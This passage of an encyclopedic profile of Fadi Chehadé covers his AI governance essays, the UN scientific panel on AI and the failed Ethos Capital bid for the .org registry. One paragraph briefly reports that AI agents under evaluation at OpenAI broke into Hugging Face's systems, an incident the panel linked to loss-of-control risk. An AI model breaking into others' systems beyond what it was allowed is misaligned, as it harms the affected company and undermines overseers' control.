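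He also accused democratic governments and "extreme activist groups" of careless interference. He cited Donald Trump's threat to regulate or close social media companies after Twitter attached a fact-check warning to two of Trump's posts. That dispute was about what people may publish on a website and had little to do with who assigns the website's name or address.

The slogan also exaggerates the engineers' role. By Chehadé's own description, engineers share decisions at ICANN with other groups, including governments, and he credited democratic governments with defeating the 2012 attempt. The essay makes a good case against letting any one government control the identifiers, but a weaker one for leaving governments out.

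### AI's Pugwash moment

By 2023 Chehadé was applying the same ideas to AI. That July, in *AI's Pugwash Moment*, he and Slaughter called for a new version of the Pugwash Conferences. The original conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. The movement shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

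Slaughter and Chehadé wanted scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. Dozens of sets of principles already existed, so the participants would concentrate on connecting the people involved and getting the measures carried out. In their essay, Slaughter and Chehadé took four tasks from a recent paper by AI researchers: ensuring safety, spreading the benefits, harmonising regulation and managing geopolitical risks. They argued that different tasks needed different kinds of institution.

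A central hub would collect evidence from many organisations about actual and possible harms from AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. They pointed to an existing proposal for a Global AI Observatory. Such a hub can identify harms but cannot act on them quickly.

Slaughter and Chehadé wanted a hierarchical international institution with the power to make decisions and carry them out, "such as a functioning UN Security Council". "Functioning" is a significant qualification, since any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can veto its decisions. The essay did not explain how a new body would avoid the same deadlock.

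**Spreading the benefits.** An innovation network would draw ideas from many members around the world, and a few hubs would turn those ideas into working projects. Each hub might serve a region or one of the UN's development goals.

To harmonise rules, they proposed digital co-governance, in which many linked groups would write and test rules together. They argued that AI was too broad and changed too fast for one regulator, and cited the internet's division of labour among specialised bodies such as ICANN and the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards.

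The essay gave no separate design for managing geopolitical risks, although the decision-making body would presumably deal with some of them.

Slaughter and Chehadé argued that internet institutions could handle political questions, citing ICANN's refusal in 2022 of Ukraine's request to remove Russia's .ru domain from the root zone. The refusal was a good example of neutrality under pressure, but it only required ICANN to leave the domain in place. A body that governs AI may have to make a powerful company stop doing something, which is much harder.

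### Two dozen scientists

Nine months later Chehadé, writing alone, proposed a simpler plan in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy, the internet, and DNA* (Chehadé, 2024). He was mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence, which he expected to far surpass human abilities. The byline identified him as chairman and managing partner of the investment firm Ethos, a position the 2023 essay's byline had left out.

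Chehadé argued that neither governments nor companies could be trusted to write the rules for AI. Governments were too slow, and he thought the European Union's AI Act might be out of date by the time it took effect. National laws also had limited reach, because AI crosses borders. Companies were racing one another for profit and would put safety last. Both might misuse AI for surveillance or to influence the public.

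He therefore wanted no more than two dozen scientists to meet and draft a framework. They would come from all the main countries developing advanced AI and be free of commercial and political pressure. His model was Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Companies would adopt the framework voluntarily, and governments would pass laws based on it "only when necessary".

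The two AI essays differ most on who takes part. The 2023 essay proposed a conference that would include philosophers and humanitarians from every continent, and co-governance involving companies, governments and civil society. Under the 2024 proposal, a small group of scientists would write the rules alone, and most developing countries would probably have no representative among them. This differs greatly from the multistakeholder governance Chehadé had defended at ICANN.

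The two plans also differ on government power. The 2023 plan included an international body that could make binding decisions, while the 2024 plan left enforcement to national governments as a fallback. If AI moves too fast for governments and crosses their borders too easily, as Chehadé argues, national enforcement will be a weak fallback. The international body might have filled the gap, but he no longer mentioned it.

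### Do the precedents support the plan?

Chehadé argued that scientists should go first in governing AI, citing Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, and the internet. He said that scientists designed the safeguards in each case and that the same approach would work for AI.

Pugwash supports only part of this, because it is better evidence that scientists can help rival governments reach agreements than that they can take the governments' place. Its scientists kept East and West talking during the Cold War and contributed ideas to arms control. But governments owned the weapons and negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on international inspections. Companies did not adopt nuclear safeguards voluntarily while states waited to see whether they were needed. The participants were also less independent than Chehadé wanted his AI scientists to be, since Soviet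 scientists could attend only with their government's approval.

Asilomar is a closer match. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that would allow most of the work to resume. The scientists acted before any law required it, but the following year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines and could withhold grants from laboratories that broke them. Much of the research took place in universities that depended on this money, and the biotechnology industry had barely begun. Today's leading AI developers are companies with billions of dollars at stake, as Chehadé pointed out, and most do not depend on government research grants.

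The internet is the precedent Chehadé knew best, but it may be the least suitable one for restraining competitors. Each network has an interest in following the internet's common rules because abandoning them would cut it off from the others. AI companies, by contrast, can gain an advantage by breaking safety rules. Suppose two companies agree to spend six months testing every new model. If only one keeps the agreement, it falls six months behind. Each therefore has a reason to cheat, even if both would be safer with the rule.

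ICANN also has leverage over companies because they need a contract with it to run a new domain ending. Two dozen AI scientists would have nothing similar to withhold from a company that ignored them.

The best reply is that some AI rules do resemble internet standards. A company that sells its models in 50 countries gains if all 50 accept the same safety test, and accident reports are more useful to everyone if companies write them in the same format. This defence works well for the 2023 essay, which used the internet as a model for harmonising rules and gave the job of acting on dangers to a body with real authority. It works less well for the 2024 essay, where Chehadé relied on voluntary adoption for the safeguards themselves. He could still answer that a framework written in advance would save governments time when they had to legislate, as the Asilomar framework did.

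Leaving the drafting to experts raises a separate problem of legitimacy. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels need political legitimacy as well as freedom from political influence. A group that excluded most of the world would struggle to gain that legitimacy, however independent its members were.

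Experts also make political choices when they decide what to leave out. Asilomar's organisers, for example, kept biological weapons off the agenda. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that a new UN panel of 40 experts, apparently trying to be neutral, left the people who build AI out of its definition of the technology, which could make it harder to hold them responsible. Chehadé's plan partly addresses this problem, because elected governments would still decide whether to turn the scientists' framework into law. But they would start from a draft that others had written, as ICANN's community had after the strawman talks.

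### The institutions that followed

The panel Salvaggio criticised is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments were due to meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

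In September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel wrote that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could keep more capable agents under control.

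The panel assesses evidence and leaves the rules to governments. It is similar to the knowledge hub in the 2023 Pugwash essay and quite different from the 2024 proposal, in which scientists would write the rules. This similarity doesn't show that Chehadé influenced the panel, because the United Nations had announced plans for an AI advisory body in its 2020 Roadmap, three years before the essay. Chehadé sat on the earlier panel whose report the Roadmap drew on, but he was one of 20 members.

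Pugwash itself helped organise a meeting on AI and nuclear weapons from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, AI company representatives, AI workers and religious leaders discussed the use of AI in nuclear command systems and launched the Rome Declaration, which contains six principles on AI, nuclear weapons and military competition. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* does not mention Chehadé. Because the meeting included companies and religious leaders, it was closer to the broad gathering he and Slaughter had proposed in 2023 than to his group of two dozen independent scientists.

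## Ethos Capital and the attempt to buy the .org registry

### From ICANN to ABRY Partners

In August 2015, seven months before he stepped down as ICANN's CEO, Chehadé announced that he would join ABRY Partners, a private equity firm in Boston, as a senior adviser on digital strategy, according to ICANNWiki. Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money, and often with debt, to sell them later at a profit. Chehadé later became a partner at ABRY. According to Ethos Capital, he helped find and manage investments there and advised the companies ABRY owned.

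In 2018 ABRY bought Donuts, which ran many of the new gTLDs that ICANN had released under Chehadé. Domain Name Wire reported that Chehadé and Erik Brooks, a longtime ABRY executive, worked on the purchase. Akram Atallah, Chehadé's former deputy at ICANN, became Donuts' chief executive. Brooks left ABRY in 2019 and founded Ethos Capital. That November, Ethos agreed to buy the Public Interest Registry (PIR), the non-profit that runs .org.

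### How .org lost its price cap

In 2002 ICANN held a competition to run .org and chose the Internet Society, a non-profit that works to widen access to the internet. The society created PIR, which took over .org from the for-profit company VeriSign in 2003. PIR gave its surplus to the society every year, a total of more than $450 million by January 2020. That month Sullivan (2020), the society's chief executive, defended the sale in a letter to ICANN that Brooks and PIR's chief executive, Jon Nevett, also signed.

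PIR charges registrars a wholesale price for each name, and the registrars set the price the public pays. Until 2019, PIR's contract with ICANN let it raise the wholesale price by up to 10 per cent a year. It did not always do so, and the price had stood at $9.93 since August 2016 (Murphy, 2020, *Ethos' .org pricing promise may be misleading*).

In March 2019 ICANN proposed a new contract with no price cap, in line with its standard contract for the new gTLDs. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, later noted in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (2020) that more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change and six supported it. PIR said it had no specific plans to raise prices and would not raise them unreasonably, according to CircleID's *We Will Not Raise Prices Unreasonably, Says .ORG Operator* (2019). The new contract took effect on 30 June.

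### The offer

The Internet Society announced the sale on 13 November 2019, four and a half months after the cap disappeared. The deal had four parts:

1. Ethos would pay the society $1.135 billion, a price the society disclosed only on 29 November, as Domain Name Wire (2019) reported. About $1 billion would become an endowment.
2. PIR would change from a non-profit into a for-profit company. This needed a court's approval in Pennsylvania, where PIR was incorporated.
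3. PIR would take on a loan that helped to pay for its own purchase.
4. ICANN would have to consent to the change of control. PIR's contract said that ICANN could not withhold consent unreasonably.

Becerra put the loan at $300 million, but ICANN, whose board could read PIR's confidential filings, put it at $360 million. ICANN's figure fits the sellers' statement that debt made up 30 per cent of the financing better, since $360 million is about 32 per cent of the purchase price.

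PIR's income would have had to support the loan. Sullivan put the interest at $24 million in the first year, well below the $58 million a year that PIR was giving the Internet Society. But according to Becerra, the principal was due in five years. Even if PIR had used the whole $58 million each year to repay it and paid no interest or tax, it would have repaid only $290 million by then. To repay the rest, it would have needed higher income, more money from investors or another loan. PIR gave ICANN projections showing that it could repay the debt on time, but Becerra complained that Ethos had not identified the new services meant to bring in the necessary revenue.

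### What 10 per cent a year would have allowed

Ethos said from the start that it would limit price rises to an average of 10 per cent a year. In February 2020 it offered to write this limit into PIR's contract with ICANN. The version in ICANN's *Specification 11 Public Interest Commitments* (2020) set the maximum wholesale price at $9.93 × 1.10ⁿ, where n was the number of full years since 30 June 2019.

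| Year beginning 30 June | Maximum price | Rise since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $9.93 | – |
| 2020 | $10.92 | 10% |
| 2021 | $12.02 | 21% |
| 2022 | $13.22 | 33% |
| 2023 | $14.54 | 46% |
| 2024 | $15.99 | 61% |
| 2025 | $17.59 | 77% |
| 2026 | $19.35 | 95% |

A charity with one name would have paid at most $9.42 more a year by the end, if its registrar passed on only that increase. Across the 10.5 million .org names, the same increase would have brought PIR about $99 million a year, more than its total revenue in 2018. The maximum increase could therefore be trivial for most users and still very valuable to the owner. People who held thousands of names for resale had much more to lose, and the sellers accused them of spreading rumours about extreme price rises.

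Because the limit was an average, PIR could also defer its increases. It could have kept the price at $9.93 for seven years and then almost doubled it in one step. Murphy (2020), in *Ethos volunteers for .org pricing handcuffs*, noted that skipping a year would allow a larger rise later. Ethos replied in CircleID's *Accountability Initiatives to Secure a Strong Future for .ORG* (2020) that it could not bring increases forward, that it had no obligation to charge the maximum and that competition would hold prices down. It was right about the first two points. Competition is a weaker safeguard, because an established charity that leaves .org has to change its website and email addresses.

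PIR had raised its price much more slowly than the proposed limit would have allowed. The price had risen from $6 at the end of 2006 to $9.93, according to the Benton Institute's *Get ready for price hikes up to 10% annually*, which works out at about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have reached about $13 in 2026.

The limit under for-profit ownership was loose and would have expired in June 2027, two years before the contract did. But if ICANN refused the sale and PIR stayed under non-profit ownership, it would have no price limit at all, as Murphy (2020) observed in *Ethos clarifies .org price rises, promises to reveal number of censored domains*.

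### The case for the sale and the case against it

The Internet Society got most of its money from .org, and an endowment would free it from relying on one business. Domain Name Wire estimated that the endowment would earn at least $50 million a year. PIR was already giving the society about that much, so the society stood to gain security more than extra income.

The sellers also argued that .org would benefit. PIR gave its surplus away and had little left to invest in new services, which Ethos promised to fund. A for-profit company had run .org until 2003 without harming it, and nearly all the registrars that sold .org names were for-profit too. Vint Cerf, the Internet Society's founding president, supported the deal.

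ICANN answered that nobody had shown why PIR could not develop the same services while remaining a non-profit. After the sale, lenders and investors would also want a return from PIR's income, in place of the society. Cara Gagliano, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that nobody pays more than $1 billion for a registry without planning to increase its profits, and that those profits would come from non-profits.

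EFF also worried about censorship. A registry can suspend a domain name, which takes down the website and email that depend on it. Opponents feared that a profit-seeking owner might do this to please a government or a business partner. By March 2020, 839 organisations and more than 25,000 people had signed a letter against the sale, according to EFF. The sellers pointed to PIR's restraint. In 2019 it suspended more than 36,000 .org names for technical abuse such as phishing, but only ten because of what was on the website. Eight of those distributed child sexual abuse material and two sold opioids illegally.

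Ethos offered a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on free expression and users' data. The council's independence was doubtful, because PIR's board would approve its members. The board could also propose to weaken the council's powers, and the council could block this only with a two-thirds vote, or six votes on a council of nine.

Some opponents objected mainly to how the society had arranged the sale. Becerra asked why it had not had buyers compete and whether it had consulted .org's users. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of PIR, called the secrecy "a failure of process", according to EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020).

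The Internet Governance Project thought both camps put too much weight on who owned PIR. It argued that whether the society or Ethos ran .org would matter little if the contract contained strong enough promises. It also criticised a rival group that wanted ICANN to hand it the registry, and considered that group's backers even more entangled with ICANN than Chehadé was. Relying on contractual promises would have been sensible if ICANN had been willing to enforce them.

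### ICANN refuses

ICANN asked PIR for more information three times, and the two agreed to extend the deadline five times. Becerra, whose office supervises charities in California, including ICANN, opened an investigation in January 2020. On 15 April he urged ICANN to reject the sale and said he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits.

ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit that had run .org responsibly for nearly 20 years with a company that owed duties to investors and carried $360 million of debt. It noted that the borrowing would benefit the Internet Society, Ethos and the other investors, not PIR or .org's users. Ethos had never run a registry, and PIR had declined to give each investor's exact share in the deal. Ethos said it planned to keep PIR for ten years, but nothing bound it to do so. The board also did not want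 ICANN to have to enforce PIR's promises to its users.

The board said Becerra's letter was one factor but was not decisive by itself. The board left PIR free to apply again if the Pennsylvania court approved the change to a for-profit company.

Ethos said that ICANN had "overstepped its purview", which it thought covered only the registry's security, stability and reliability, according to Financier Worldwide's *Ethos Capital's $1bn .org domain name purchase blocked*. Digital Watch's *The .org controversy* reports that the Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator. ICANN maintained that PIR's contracts let it consider all the circumstances, including the public interest. No tribunal ruled on the dispute, because the parties ended their agreement and PIR promised not to challenge the decision. The society said that PIR was no longer for sale, according to the Public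 Interest Registry's *Continued Stability for .ORG*.

The refusal did not bring back the price cap. The registrar Namecheap had challenged ICANN's decision to remove it. An independent review panel found that ICANN had not been open enough and that its board should have made the decision, as ICANN acknowledged in Domain Name Wire's *ICANN on Namecheap decision* (2023). The panel recommended that ICANN reconsider but did not cancel the contract, according to Domain Incite's *IRP panel tells ICANN to stop being so secretive, again*. In November 2024 the board decided to leave .org without a cap, according to ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024). In July 2025 a California court declined to turn the panel's recommendations into orders, BTW Media reported.

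### The conflict-of-interest complaint

When Ethos announced the deal, its website listed only Brooks and Nora Abusitta-Ouri, the former ICANN executive who had written *Digital Norms* with Chehadé earlier that year. The same day, Domain Name Wire found Chehadé's name in Whois, the public record of domain name registrants. He had registered ethoscapital.org on 7 May 2019, shortly before Ethos Capital was formed in Delaware. According to DomainGang's *Dot .ORGy*, PIR then confirmed that his firm, Chehadé & Company, was advising Ethos.

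Critics alleged that Chehadé was exploiting policies he had made at ICANN. The Register's *Internet world despairs as non-profit .org sold for $$$$* (2019) argued that his actions as chief executive had led directly to the buyout. In 2015, ICANN began moving older registries to terms from its new standard contract, and it signed several of these agreements after he accepted the job at ABRY. Domain Incite's *I attempt to answer ICA's questions about the "terrible blunder" .org acquisition* held him ultimately responsible for that policy because it began under him. The article did not show that he had any part in the .org contract, which ICANN signed more than three years after he left.

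Some people also suspected that he had known in advance that ICANN would remove the cap. The Internet Governance Project stressed that he had registered Ethos's domain name a week before the date it gave for the removal. But ICANN had published the proposal in March, so anyone following .org could have seen the opportunity. Domain Incite thought that Ethos and the Internet Society were probably already in talks by May. Nevett told Domain Incite that neither ICANN nor PIR had known of any talks when they finalised the contract, and it saw no particular reason to disbelieve him.

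Ethos's links with ICANN went beyond Chehadé and Abusitta-Ouri. After ICANN asked about its own former employees, Ethos's side disclosed that Allen Grogan, ICANN's former chief contract compliance officer, was an adviser. Domain Incite concluded that ICANN had no rule making former executives wait before taking such work. Chehadé had in any case left ICANN more than three and a half years before Ethos announced the deal. ICANN did not mention him in its published reasons for refusing consent.

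These reports showed that Chehadé advised the buyer and that Ethos had left him off its website, but not that he broke a rule or used confidential information. It was still fair to complain about the secrecy, since .org's users had good reason to want to know that ICANN's former chief executive was helping a company that needed ICANN's consent.

Domain Name Wire reported that Ethos's website did not list Chehadé in mid-June 2020 but listed him as co-CEO by mid-July, while his LinkedIn page still listed him as a partner at ABRY. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which honoured him that year as one of its "Great Immigrants", also called him co-CEO. Ethos later gave his title as "Founder & Managing Partner", although Brooks had signed a letter to four members of Congress in January 2020 as "Founder and CEO".

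Domain Name Wire said many observers might wonder whether Ethos had always intended Chehadé to be co-CEO and had left him off the website to avoid controversy. His later title of founder fits that suspicion, but firms also give that title to people who join early, so it does not prove what his role was during the bid.

### Donuts, Afilias and Identity Digital

Ethos soon bought into the domain business another way. By 1 April 2021 it had become the majority shareholder of Donuts, which Brooks and Chehadé had helped ABRY to buy (Neylon, 2021, *Secretive Investment Company Ethos Capital Now Owns Donuts*). Donuts had just taken over Afilias, the contractor that ran .org's technical systems for PIR.

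This gave Ethos a role in running .org but not ownership of the registry. When a charity bought a .org name, its registrar sent the order to Afilias's systems, which added the name to the master list and made it work across the internet. PIR paid Afilias for this service, but PIR held the contract with ICANN, set the wholesale price and decided when to suspend a name. Afilias's new owner could earn money from PIR's fees and had to keep .org running reliably, but it could not raise prices or sell the registry.

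Donuts was itself the registry for its own gTLDs, so there Ethos gained control of the business as well as the technology. ICANN's refusal in 2020 had not ruled this out. Its board had said expressly that it was not passing judgement on private equity firms owning registries, and had based its decision on .org's history as a home for non-profits.

Ethos owns Identity Digital, formerly called Donuts. Domain Incite describes Ethos as a $2.21 billion firm that Chehadé helps manage. The group also acquired, through Afilias, the company that runs .io, the domain assigned to the British Indian Ocean Territory. Afilias had bought that company for $70 million in 2017.

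Chehadé co-founded Ethos and is its managing partner, according to the Doha Forum's *Fadi Chehade*. He also chairs the PAX Foundation, which promotes economic revival and cross-border cooperation in the Levant, the region that includes Lebanon.
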